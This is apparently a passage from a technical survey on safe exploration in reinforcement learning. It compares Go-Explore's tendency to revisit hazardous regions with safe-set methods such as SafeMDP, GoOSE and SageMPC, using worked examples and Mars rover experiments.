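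The hand-made rule for Montezuma's Revenge could produce a more lasting preference. It adds 0.1 to a cell's weight for each neighbour to the left or right that is missing from the archive. If entering the next square always ends the episode, that square never gets into the archive and the cell keeps its extra 0.1. For two cells on the highest level reached, both with a count of 399 and no key bonus, the weight is 0.05 in the open hall and 0.15 beside the pit. The ratio keeps growing as the counts rise. The rule therefore keeps sending the agent back to the pit, but it doesn't single out danger, since a solid wall would have the same effect.

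These ratios come from applying the published formulas to invented counts. The size of the effect in a real run depends on how often the agent visits each cell.

An engineer can reduce the pull toward unsafe regions by changing the selection weights. AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore*, an implementation for testing autonomous vehicles, gives every cell in which an episode has ended a zero chance of selection. It doesn't exclude the cell one step earlier, so the program can still select states where failure is already unavoidable. It also adds 1 to every cell's count score, which makes low counts matter less. Before an adjustment for reward, a cell visited once and chosen once scores about 1.4, and a cell visited and chosen a hundred times scores about 1.04.

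### A constructed map of 400 cells

In an invented example, a map has 400 cells, 120 of them beside a hazard. Half of the exploration attempts from those 120 cells end in a crash, and attempts from the other 280 never do. A broad search makes ten attempts from every cell, 4,000 in total. Of these, 1,200 start beside the hazard, so the expected number of crashes is 600.

A goal-directed search stays in a 40-cell corridor that leads to the goal. Eight of the cells are beside the hazard. With ten attempts per cell, 80 of the 400 attempts start beside the hazard and 40 crash.

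The corridor search has one-fifteenth as many crashes as the broad search, mostly because it makes one-tenth as many attempts. Its crash rate per attempt is only a third lower, at 10% instead of 15%, because 20% of its cells are beside the hazard instead of 30%. If the whole corridor ran along the hazard, the search would crash 200 times in 400 attempts. That is fewer crashes than the broad search has, but more than three times its crash rate.

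The broad search can also become safer without a goal. Suppose the program multiplies each cell's weight by its survival rate, the fraction of attempts from that cell that don't crash. All the cells start with a weight of 1. The 280 safe cells keep that weight, and the 120 beside the hazard drop to 0.5, for a total of 280 + 60 = 340. The share of attempts that start beside the hazard falls from 30% to 60/340, or about 17.6%. Half of those attempts crash, so the number of crashes per 1,000 attempts falls from 150 to about 88.

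| Search | Attempts | Expected crashes | Crashes per 1,000 attempts | Average attempts up to the first crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole map | 4,000 | 600 | 150 | 6.7 |
| Whole map, weighted by survival | 4,000 | 353 | 88 | 11.3 |
| Corridor | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Corridor, weighted by survival | 400 | 22 | 56 | 18 |

The last column assumes that the program draws each starting cell at random according to its weight.

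Survival weighting reduces the effort wasted on attempts that are cut short and on doomed states. A doomed state has a survival rate of zero, so it is never drawn. The weighting doesn't reduce the effort spent on a safe hallway that leads nowhere, or on a storeroom that is off-limits but harmless inside. Confining the search to the corridor removes most of the irrelevant states, but the agent remains just as likely to crash from any given cell beside the hazard. Combining the two changes helps because they reduce different kinds of waste.

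The weighting slows exploration near the hazard. Each cell there now gets about 5.9 attempts instead of 10, so if the only way to some part of the map runs past the hazard, the search will take about 1.7 times as long to make the same number of attempts near the hazard. The engineer can strengthen the penalty by squaring the survival rate, which lowers the crash rate to about 48 per 1,000 but cuts the attempts from each hazardous cell to about 3.2. Giving these cells no weight would prevent every crash in the example, but the agent would never explore from them and would miss anything it could reach only from there.

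### What the agent has to know first

The agent can limit its search to the corridor only if it knows where the goal is and has good evidence that the corridor leads there. A map or a rough model of the building could provide this information, but the agent saves no effort if the corridor turns out to be blocked. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that knows nothing about the layout must explore a good deal before it has a corridor to follow.

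To weight by survival, the agent needs a survival rate for every cell. If it measures these rates by trial, one attempt from each of the 400 cells would cause 60 crashes, more than the whole corridor search, and half of the hazardous cells would still look safe because the agent happened to survive there. After three attempts from each cell, the agent would have crashed 180 times, and about 15 hazardous cells would still have caused no crashes. The reduction to 88 crashes per 1,000 therefore assumes that the agent knows the rates from the start.

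An agent can identify unsafe states with fewer crashes. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists three tools that researchers have used for this: a Gaussian process, the value functions of related tasks, and a classifier trained on states that someone has labelled safe or dangerous. A Gaussian process or a classifier can generalise from one crash to similar cells nearby, so the agent doesn't have to crash in each of them. According to the survey, outside knowledge of this sort can be expensive and is not always available.

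The agent could also pass information backwards along its own routes. AST Toolbox does this with reward. When it updates a cell, it adjusts the estimated value of each earlier cell on the route, working back to the start. An engineer could pass crash records back in the same way, lowering a cell's weight when routes through it keep ending in crashes. This would identify doomed states several steps before impact. It would also penalise a safe junction where one branch leads to a cliff and the other to the goal, unless the program kept separate records for each branch.

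Ecoffet and colleagues explain how penalising damage in the reward can backfire. They imagine a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. There are few survivors, so at first the robot is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone. If it loses reward for damage, it may learn to stop exploring, so the reward becomes deceptive as well as sparse. Changing the selection weights avoids this problem because they only affect where the next round starts. The policy that the robot finally uses would still need its own cost limit.

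### A moment of computing or a robot

In a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time, the difference between the two searches in the example may hardly matter. If an attempt takes a tenth of a second, the broad search takes under seven minutes and the corridor search takes 40 seconds. An engineer with a simulator could reasonably accept all 600 crashes in exchange for a search that doesn't depend on guessing the right corridor. In a larger problem, where a search takes weeks, a tenfold difference in attempts would matter a good deal, but the concern would still be the total computing time rather than the crashes.

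Ecoffet and colleagues expect most applications of reinforcement learning to start in a simulator, partly because current algorithms take unsafe actions and can damage a real robot. In Montezuma's Revenge, where losing a life carried no penalty, their policy-based Go-Explore agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. As a result, it often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the emulator then kept it from going on to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues solved this by ending the episode at the first death.

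With physical robots, crashes account for most of the cost. If each crash destroys a $20,000 robot, the broad search costs $12 million in robots and the corridor search $800,000. Few laboratories would pay either sum, but the case for a narrow search is much stronger here.

If the only robot is irreplaceable, the first crash ends the search, so the total number of crashes no longer matters. On average, that crash comes at about the 7th attempt in the broad search and the 10th in the corridor search. With survival weighting, the broad search lasts until about the 11th, slightly longer than the plain corridor search. The robot is about as likely to complete all 400 corridor attempts as to win 80 coin tosses in a row. Limiting the search to what the task needs reduces exposure to danger, but it is not a safety method. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal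 Agent* (2020) argues more generally that exploration needs new priorities in environments where an agent can always destroy itself.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have run Go-Explore with a cost signal or on a safety benchmark such as the island grid of Leike and colleagues. The claim that it wastes effort on unsafe regions is based on how the algorithm works and on experiments with related methods. The Atari results don't settle the question because they measure scores, rooms and cells, not how many rounds ended in a death or how many archived states were ones from which death was unavoidable.

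In the closest experiment, *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses Go-Explore to look for crashes in a simulation where an autonomous car approaches a pedestrian crossing the road. The learning agent controls what happens around the car, not the car itself, and tries to find the most likely way to make the car fail. Other methods often need a hint, such as extra reward for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together. Without one, the agent may get useful reward only when a failure occurs, and a reward for likely events can lead it away from failures. Go-Explore found failures without the hint, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

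This shows that Go-Explore can reach rare crashes that the reward doesn't lead to, as we would expect from a method that doesn't account for danger. It doesn't show how often Go-Explore would crash while searching for something else, because crashes were the goal here and an attempt that ended in one counted as a success rather than wasted effort.

An earlier study of the same testing method, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), reports a pattern that resembles the problem of doomed states. The search tended to find scenarios in which no car could have avoided the failure, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider and more useful range of failures. The search did not use Go-Explore, whose archive might reduce the repetition, since repeated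 visits lower a cell's weight, but the archive has no similar way to recognise that a failure was unavoidable.

*First return, then explore* suggests a variant of Go-Explore, untested at the time, that would collect diverse catastrophes in simulation in order to learn to explore safely in the real world. The simulated search would then aim to reach unsafe regions, and a method that avoided them would give the robot fewer examples of failure to learn from.

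The most direct evidence that unconstrained coverage breaks safety limits comes from algorithms of a different family from Go-Explore. *ActSafe* (2024) compares two methods that explore to learn how a system moves, using a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. OPAX has no safety rule, while ActSafe plans cautiously wherever its model is uncertain. Both covered the state space well, but only OPAX violated the safety constraints while learning. A version of ActSafe without the cautious planning was also unsafe. In these small tasks, at least, the agent could cover the space well without entering the unsafe part. OPAX has no archive and chooses its actions differently from Go-Explore, so its violations are weak evidence of how often Go-Explore would crash.

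## Can an agent cover a space without entering its unsafe parts?

To cover a large, unmapped space without crashing, an agent needs a way to test a move before making it. It can check whether it could get back afterwards, or use measurements from safe places to predict whether the next place is safe. The main methods do both.

### A way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This definition needs no separate term for crashes, because a crashed agent can't return. For a helicopter learning to fly, δ = 0.98 means at least a 98% chance of landing safely when the operator ends the experiment.

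The agent must be able to pick the return policy with the knowledge it has. A robot might drop into a room with two exits, knowing that one leads home but not which one. A way home certainly exists, but the move is still unsafe if a wrong choice can't be undone.

Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by encoding a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, as an agent's journey home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three entries, and each entry is a variable or its negation. Solving it means setting every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true entry. In the journey, each clause becomes a stage with three parallel squares, and the agent can pass through a square only if its entry is true. The agent doesn't know which variables are true. It has some chance of getting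 home if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safety would also be a fast test for whether the puzzle can be solved.

They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Suppose a robot can step down to a lower square, and the only way back up crosses a square whose height it can't yet see. Four of the five possible heights would let it pass, so its chance of returning is 80%. The way is either open or permanently blocked, so trying again wouldn't help. But a naive planner would replace the unknown move with an average one that works 80% of the time on each attempt. The robot could then keep trying until it succeeded, so the planner would wrongly put its chance of returning at 100%.

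Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged world but subtract a penalty of 2p(1 − p) for each attempt, where p is the probability that the move is possible. With p = 0.8, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. The robot in the averaged world needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 60%. They prove that the estimate never exceeds the true chance, but it can be much lower. Here the estimated probability of failure is 40%, twice the true 20%. The planner first finds the return policy with the highest estimate, then solves a CMDP for the exploration policy that collects the most novelty bonus while keeping the estimate at δ or above. It repeats both steps after every move.

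In their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of the squares around it. An explorer that follows only novelty bonuses drops into a hole and gets stuck before it has seen the whole map. With δ = 1, the safe explorer refuses a move that has an 80% chance of being reversible, although much larger bonuses lie beyond it. By the calculation above, it makes the move once δ falls to about 0.6, rather than 0.8. In another world, it puts off a descent until it has seen enough of the map to find a way back.

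A larger test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of up to only 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run by how much it reduced the entropy of the height map, which measures uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
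| --- | --- | --- |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strict setting of 0.98 more than doubled what it learned. Among the three safe settings, though, more caution meant less learning, and the rover learned almost five times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98. A requirement of 1 was impossible to meet on this terrain. The naive averaged planner did as badly as the planner with no safety requirement, even with its own requirement set at 0.98.

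On randomly generated grids, too, adding the safety constraint increased the share of squares that the robot uncovered. These results depend on the robot having no reset, and considerable risk remains. Setting δ to 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance that the robot will be unable to return, which few operators would accept for a real rover. Because the planner starts afresh after every move, δ limits the risk at each step, not over the whole run.

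### Growing a safe set

Moldovan and Abbeel's planner evaluates probabilities of return across the whole map at every step. An approach that needs less computation considers whether a place is safe separately from whether the robot can get in and out. It comes from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for problems such as choosing the settings of a spinal cord stimulator. SafeOpt looks for the best setting without trying an unsafe one. However, it can jump from any setting to any other, while a robot has to drive through the places in between.

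Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted the idea to robots in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, has no task reward and explores only to find every state that the robot can safely reach.

The robot starts in a small set of states known to be safe, and it must be able to travel between them. A single state is enough if the robot can stay there. The robot takes noisy measurements of a safety function, such as the steepness of the ground. From these, a Gaussian process gives a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on the function's value at every state s. SafeMDP keeps the tightest bounds so far, so a state that it has certified as safe stays certified.

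A state s passes the safety test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two states, h is the lowest acceptable value, and L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much safety can change per unit of distance. Passing this test is not enough for a robot that has to drive. SafeMDP adds a state to its pessimistic safe set only if the robot can enter it in one move from the existing set and can also get back to that set through states that pass the test. This second requirement is returnability.

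The robot could now measure anywhere in the set, but most measurements deep inside it would add nothing new. SafeMDP looks for expanders, using the optimistic reading of the data. A state s is an expander if at least one uncertified state s′ satisfies

u(s) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

A state s is an expander if at least one more state would pass the safety test when a measurement at s turned out as well as the data allow. The robot picks the expander with the widest gap between the bounds u and l, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the bounds. It stops when no expanders are left or when the gap at every expander is below a chosen accuracy.

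Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually identifies as safe every state it could safely reach and identify at that accuracy. Their upper bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the reachable safe area, and is higher if safety changes quickly from place to place.

### A corridor with a drop at the end

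In this example, a robot explores a corridor of squares one metre apart, numbered from 0. A square is safe if its safety value is at least 0, and the value changes by at most 1 per metre, so L = 1. Every reading is accurate to within 0.2. The example uses only the Lipschitz bound, without the Gaussian process. It also lets the robot add several squares at once, while SafeMDP adds only those one move away.

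| Round | Square measured | Range of values there | Certified squares afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 4 |

After the first reading, square 2 must have a value of at least 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, so it is safe. Square 3 could be as low as −0.9, so it stays outside the pessimistic set. Square 1 lies between 1.1 and 3.5, and square 2 between 0.1 and 4.5. Both are expanders, but the robot measures square 2 next because its range is wider and a reading near 4.5 there would certify squares up to square 6. The actual reading is lower and certifies one more square.

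After the fourth reading, the value of square 5 could be anywhere between −0.6 and 1.8, so the square belongs only to the optimistic safe set. Square 4 would need a value of at least 1 to certify square 5 as safe, but the data already limit square 4's value to at most 0.8. The other squares are too far away to certify it. No expanders are left, so the robot stops.

Suppose the true value of square 5 is −0.3 because the floor drops away there. The robot has then mapped every safe square without going over the edge. If the true value were +0.3, the robot would have stopped in the same place and missed a safe square. It cannot tell the two cases apart without taking a risk.

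If there were a ledge between squares 2 and 3 that the robot could drop down but not climb, squares 3 and 4 would still pass the safety test but fail on returnability. The pessimistic set would then end at square 2 unless a second safe route led back.

The choice of L has a large effect. With L = 2, the first reading certifies only square 1. If the value there is between 1.5 and 1.9, no measurement can certify square 2, and the robot stops with two squares instead of five. With L = 0.4, the first reading appears to guarantee a value of at least 0.1 at square 5, so the robot treats the drop as safe floor and drives over it.

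### The edge of a crater on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from Mars, in a simulated area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. It started on fairly flat ground, but one corner of the map had a hill it couldn't climb, and another had a crater it could enter but not leave. Each method had 525 iterations, with one measurement per iteration, and a run ended early if the rover attempted an unsafe action.

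SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. It went around the crater without entering it, and left out some safe squares near the rim because it would have needed more data to certify them. The map has 8,400 squares, so a single measurement often helped certify many of them. Coverage in this experiment therefore means that the rover has established which squares are safe, whether or not it has visited them.

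Each comparison method lacked some part of SafeMDP. Without expanders, the rover measured wherever it was most uncertain within the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the reachable area. Without returnability, it avoided steep slopes but soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it checked only whether its movement model offered a way back. That model treated Mars as flat, so there seemed to be a way back from every square, and the rover crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe action. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action after exploring for a while.

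The experiment supports the design more than it supports the proof. The proof requires wide confidence bounds that grow during the run. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed them at about 1.4 standard deviations, so a normally distributed value would fall below the lower bound about 8% of the time. They also tuned the Gaussian process for both safety and good coverage, and certified squares directly from its bounds, using the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The rover stayed safe with these looser settings on one map, and the 5-degree margin may have helped.

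### How much the starting knowledge matters

The guarantee depends on a known safe starting point, a safety function that changes smoothly and a model that fits that function. SafeMDP also requires exact knowledge of where each move leads. These are strong requirements for a robot in an unfamiliar place. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that SafeOpt assumes a known Lipschitz constant, and that some popular variants compute the safe set without it. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the constant is usually unknown, and a worst-case value is often so large that the safe set can hardly grow.

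*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how far this kind of expansion can go. In its setting, the robot knows which states are forbidden but isn't sure where its actions lead. For each action in each state, an uncertain model lists all the next states that are still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the robot can stay safe forever, even if every action leads to the worst next state on its list.

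The robot first finds the largest feasible zone under its current model and collects data throughout it. Inside the zone, it replaces each list of possible next states with the outcome it observed. Outside the zone, it crosses off next states that would require the system to change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows. Shorter lists can make the feasible zone larger, so the robot repeats the cycle until neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues call this end point the equilibrium of safe exploration.

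They also prove that some form of continuity is necessary. The zone can grow only if the model improves outside it, and all the data come from inside, so what happens inside must be informative about what happens outside. Even with continuity, the final zone can be smaller than the one a robot with perfect knowledge would use, and expanding outward from the start will probably miss a safe region that no safe path leads to.

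Yang and colleagues' experiments used small simulated systems and caused no safety violations, but the size of the final zone varied widely. It was 95.8% of the true maximum for a unicycle steering around an obstacle and about 52% for a pendulum. They can't say how much of that shortfall comes from the equilibrium and how much from an approximation in their algorithm.

In a third system, a double integrator (an object whose velocity the agent controls through its acceleration), expansion failed abruptly when the estimated Lipschitz constant was too high. The agent found the whole of the largest possible zone with the true constant, 1.73, and with an estimate of 1.90, but it found only 1.08% of the zone with an estimate of 2.00.

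The coarse grid probably explains why the drop is so sudden. Positions and velocities were whole numbers, so the distance between two next states could be 1.41 or 2, but nothing in between. At 1.90, an observation at a neighbouring point still ruled out next states two units away, but at 2.00 it no longer did. A finer grid might give a more gradual decline, though in the pendulum task a larger constant also cut the zone sharply, from 52% to under 9%.

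The robot's initial knowledge mattered just as much. If it began with an exact model of a small region around its resting point, it could find the whole zone. When Yang and colleagues shrank the radius of that region from 2 to 1, the robot found only 0.44% of the zone.

They suggest starting with an estimate of the Lipschitz constant that is too high and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. This is hard to ensure when the true value is unknown. They point to statistical methods that estimate it by extrapolating from the steepest changes in samples of recorded data. But if all the data come from gentle terrain, they may not show that there are cliffs elsewhere.

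### Cheaper calculations and longer drives

Expansion can also take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues show that finding every next state that the Lipschitz constant rules out is NP-hard, because each candidate must fit into a complete set of mutually consistent outcomes. Their faster test compares outcomes only two at a time. It never removes a possible outcome, but it leaves some impossible ones in place. Even so, its worst-case time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, which they note may be too slow for systems with many dimensions.

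The computing time for Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of readings. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) avoids this by using a simpler statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts the value of a square by averaging the readings taken within a fixed distance of it. The paper builds on *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), which combined SafeOpt's safe sets with an estimator whose computing time grew in proportion to the number of readings. The 2026 program stores running totals for every square, and a new reading changes only the totals of nearby squares, so each update takes the same time however many readings came before.

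Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, maintains both the pessimistic and optimistic safe sets. An expander is a square in the pessimistic set from which one move leads to a square that is only in the optimistic set. The robot measures at the most uncertain expander until it knows the safe area accurately enough, and only then pursues reward.

The bound on the estimator's error has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The other stays fixed at L times the averaging distance, because readings from neighbouring squares may differ from the value at the square itself. This fixed part makes the algorithm more cautious about adding squares, and Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more iterations than the competing Gaussian process method.

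On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, about a sixth of it unsafe, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time. SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and violated the safety limit once. The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many states, 1,979 against 674. This count is weaker evidence than the timing, because 1,979 can't be a count of distinct squares on a grid of 1,600, and SNO-MDP was running with a rule that stops expansion early.

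For a rover, driving time may matter more than computing time. Moldovan and Abbeel put the top speed of NASA's Mars Science Laboratory at about 20 metres in 16.6 minutes. At that speed, it would travel 20 centimetres in the ten seconds saved, while an extra iteration can require a drive of many metres. The saving would matter more on a slow onboard processor or in a run with thousands of measurements, where the cubic growth in computing time dominates. In a short run with an expensive robot, the method that needs fewer measurements could easily be the better choice.

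### Safe ground that the task doesn't need

If the assumptions hold, the design makes crashes rare. Requiring the robot to be able to return to safety also keeps it out of states where a crash is unavoidable. The robot never reaches a storeroom whose only entrance is a forbidden aisle. The remaining effort goes into exploring safe places unrelated to the task.

Expanders reduce some of that effort. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) shows that a robot can explore everything within its safe reach by reducing its uncertainty only near the boundary of the safe set, so it can ignore much of the interior. But as *Transductive Active Learning* points out, SafeOpt still expands in every direction, including those already known to be worse.

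On the invented map of 400 cells, a method like SafeMDP could avoid nearly all of the 600 crashes expected from the broad search. If safe paths connected all the cells, it would still map all 400, while a goal-directed variant might need to map only the 40 in the corridor.

Yang and colleagues argue for mapping a larger area because a robot confined to a small zone may be unable to do any task, and a wider zone gives it more chances to find high reward. Murali and colleagues' results on Mars fit this argument. CoLSafe-MDP's final policy earned an average reward of 0.98 there, compared with 0.57 for the method that stopped expanding early. On a smaller artificial grid, however, the two methods reached about the same best reward. The rewards on Mars were randomly generated, so the rover had no prior reason to search in any particular direction. An operator who already knows where the goal is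 has much less to gain from mapping everything else.

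## How much exploration does a known goal save?

On the invented map of 400 cells, the goal-directed search made a tenth as many attempts as the broad one because it was told from the start that only a 40-cell corridor mattered. A real agent seldom has that information. It may have its target's location, but the shortest route could cross an undiscovered drop. Five algorithms published between 2019 and 2026 use the task to determine which places the agent tests for safety, or when it stops testing. In all five, the agent moves only through a pessimistic safe set, as in SafeMDP, so the goal changes how much the agent explores but not how cautious it is.

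### The best goal not yet ruled out

The clearest example of goal-focused search is SageMPC, the algorithm in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*. The agent starts with a model of how its vehicle moves but no map of the obstacles. It tries to minimize a loss function, such as its distance from a target. A Gaussian process gives an upper and a lower bound on how safe each place is.

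The agent uses these bounds to compute two goals. The pessimistic goal is the lowest-loss place that it can already reach and return from safely. The optimistic goal is the lowest-loss place that it could reach and return from if every place it hasn't ruled out were safe. The vehicle must be able to come to rest at both places.

If the pessimistic goal is at least as good as the optimistic one, the agent drives there and stops exploring. Otherwise, it looks at the safe places where the gap between the bounds is still at least ε, an accuracy the user chooses, and drives to the one closest to the optimistic goal. There it takes a measurement, updates the bounds and computes both goals again.

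Suppose a robot's target is 10 metres east along a hallway, and a second hallway leads west to a dead end. The loss is the robot's remaining distance to the target.

| Last measurement | Safe as far as | Pessimistic goal | Optimistic goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 m | 2 m (loss 8) | 10 m (loss 0) |
| At 2 m | 5 m | 5 m (loss 5) | 10 m (loss 0) |
| At 5 m | 7 m | 7 m (loss 3) | 10 m (loss 0) |
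| At 7 m | 7 m | 7 m (loss 3) | 7 m (loss 3) |

The last measurement shows that the floor just beyond 7 metres is unsafe. The only route to the target crosses that floor, so the robot rules the target out. The two goals now coincide, and the robot stops after three measurements without testing the western hallway, which SafeMDP would also have mapped.

The outcome changes if the western hallway might loop round to the target. The target then stays in the optimistic set after the last measurement, with a loss of 0, so the robot has to keep exploring. It has already narrowed the bounds beside the gap to less than ε, so the nearest place that still qualifies for a measurement is somewhere else. The search eventually moves into the western hallway. A robot that only moved to the best place it had certified would stay at 7 metres permanently. According to the SageMPC paper, this simpler strategy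 often works but can get stuck in this way.

If the robot measures closeness by straight-line distance, it may take a while to turn west because it will first explore all the uncertain places near the gap. The user can choose a different measure, such as the shortest travel time to the optimistic goal.

The stopping test is reliable as long as the bounds contain the true safety function. The optimistic set then includes every place that is safe by a margin of at least ε, so no reachable place with that margin has a lower loss than the place where the agent stops. The agent may still miss a better place that is safe by less than ε.

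An earlier version in the same paper sends the vehicle back to its safe starting set after every measurement. SageMPC instead plans the next measurement from wherever the vehicle is, as long as the plan ends where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. If no such plan reaches a place with enough uncertainty, the vehicle returns to the safe set and replans from there.

### A separate program that picks the target

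SageMPC needs a loss function that the user can specify in advance. In other tasks, the agent finds out what is worth visiting only as it learns. For such tasks, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), separate the choice of target from the test of safety. Their GoOSE algorithm is an add-on for learning methods that ignore safety.

The learning program proposes a point from the optimistic safe set. If the point is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there and reports what it finds. If not, GoOSE has the agent take measurements from safe places until it has either certified the point as safe or ruled it out to the chosen accuracy. If the agent rules the point out, it is no longer an option, and the learning program proposes another.

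To choose each measurement, GoOSE first ranks the uncertified states by priority, for example by how easily the agent could travel from each to the proposed point if every state in the optimistic set were safe. It then takes the highest-ranked states that a single favourable measurement could certify, and sends the agent to the most uncertain expander that could certify them.

Suppose one uncertified square on the eastern edge of the safe set is 6 moves from the proposed point, and another on the western edge is 14 moves away. SafeMDP would measure on the western side if the bounds there were wider. GoOSE measures on the eastern side first, and on the western side only if no expander in the east could still help. If every state had the same priority, GoOSE would choose its measurements the same way SafeMDP does.

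The two algorithms also differ in how fast the safe set grows. In each iteration, SafeMDP adds only states that are one move away, while GoOSE repeats its safety test until the set stops growing. If data from one end of a chain of 50 states are enough to certify each state from the one before, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one iteration and SafeMDP needs 49. This improvement does not depend on the goal, so it makes it harder to tell from a comparison of the two algorithms how much exploration the goal saves.

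Turchetta and colleagues prove that, once the agent has taken the safety measurements it needs, a deterministic learning program proposes the same points as it would if it had been given the safe set at the start. Any guarantee that the program finds the best point therefore still holds, but only for the best point within that safe set.

### Moves that can go wrong

SageMPC and GoOSE assume that the agent knows exactly where each move leads, which isn't true on ice or loose sand. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* introduces ASE (Analogous Safe-state Exploration) for environments where outcomes are random and the agent has to learn their probabilities. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It has to find out which harmless-looking actions, such as a step that makes a tightrope walker lose her balance, lead to a situation where every option is dangerous.

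The tightrope also illustrates how ASE learns safely. A walker can practise on a rope a few feet above the ground because a step moves her along it just as it would on the high rope. ASE must be given a list of such analogies, with a limit on how much the outcome probabilities can differ within each pair.

The agent computes an optimistic plan, the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable probabilities that the data so far allow. It then lists every action the plan might use. If all of them are in the safe set, the agent follows the plan. If some are not, it looks for the listed actions at the edge of the safe set, which are untested actions available in states it already considers safe. It practises only the analogous actions that could show that these edge actions are safe and that there is a way back from them. For example, if the plan crosses an eastern rope, the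 agent does not practise for a western one.

To certify an action with random outcomes as safe, the agent must know every state it could lead to. ASE therefore assumes a known minimum probability for every possible outcome. If the minimum is 0.1, the chance of not seeing a particular outcome in 100 tries is at most 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Without a minimum, a fatal outcome could be so rare that no fixed number of tries would reliably reveal it.

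*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to random outcomes, but with different starting knowledge. The robot knows the probability of each outcome and has to learn which places are safe. Suppose a rover aims for a square and slides into the square on its left one time in ten. GoOSE would certify only the square the rover aimed for. Safe Stochastic Explorer requires both squares to be safe and a way back from each that still works if the rover slides again on the way. It then chooses measurements much as GoOSE does, starting with the uncertified states that matter most for reaching the target.

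This is more demanding, so a rover that slides a lot will certify fewer squares. In continuous spaces, where tracking exact sets of states is too difficult, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement for a way back. The robot still avoids places it cannot certify as safe, but it may get stuck before it reaches the target. They also adapt the method for robots that must push objects of unknown weight or stability, such as pantry items, and test it in simulation and on a physical robot arm.

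### Stopping a broad search early

In SNO-MDP, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the agent doesn't know where the rewards are, so it has no target to explore towards. It first enlarges the safe set in all directions, then looks for the best policy inside it. Reward can end the first stage early but doesn't otherwise affect it.

The paper's stopping rule, ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety), has the agent compute the best policy for an altered map. States in the pessimistic set get the lowest reward consistent with the data, and states only in the optimistic set get the highest. This makes leaving the pessimistic set look as attractive as the data allow. If the best policy still never leaves it, a larger safe set would not help, and the agent starts collecting reward.

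In an example with a single choice and no later rewards, the best square inside the safe set has an estimated reward of 5, give or take 1, and a square outside has an estimated reward of 4, give or take 2. Under the rule, the agent compares the low end of the inside estimate, 4, with the high end of the outside estimate, 6. Because 6 is higher, the agent keeps testing for safety. If more data change the outside estimate to 3, give or take 0.5, its high end falls to 3.5, which is below 4, and the agent stops.

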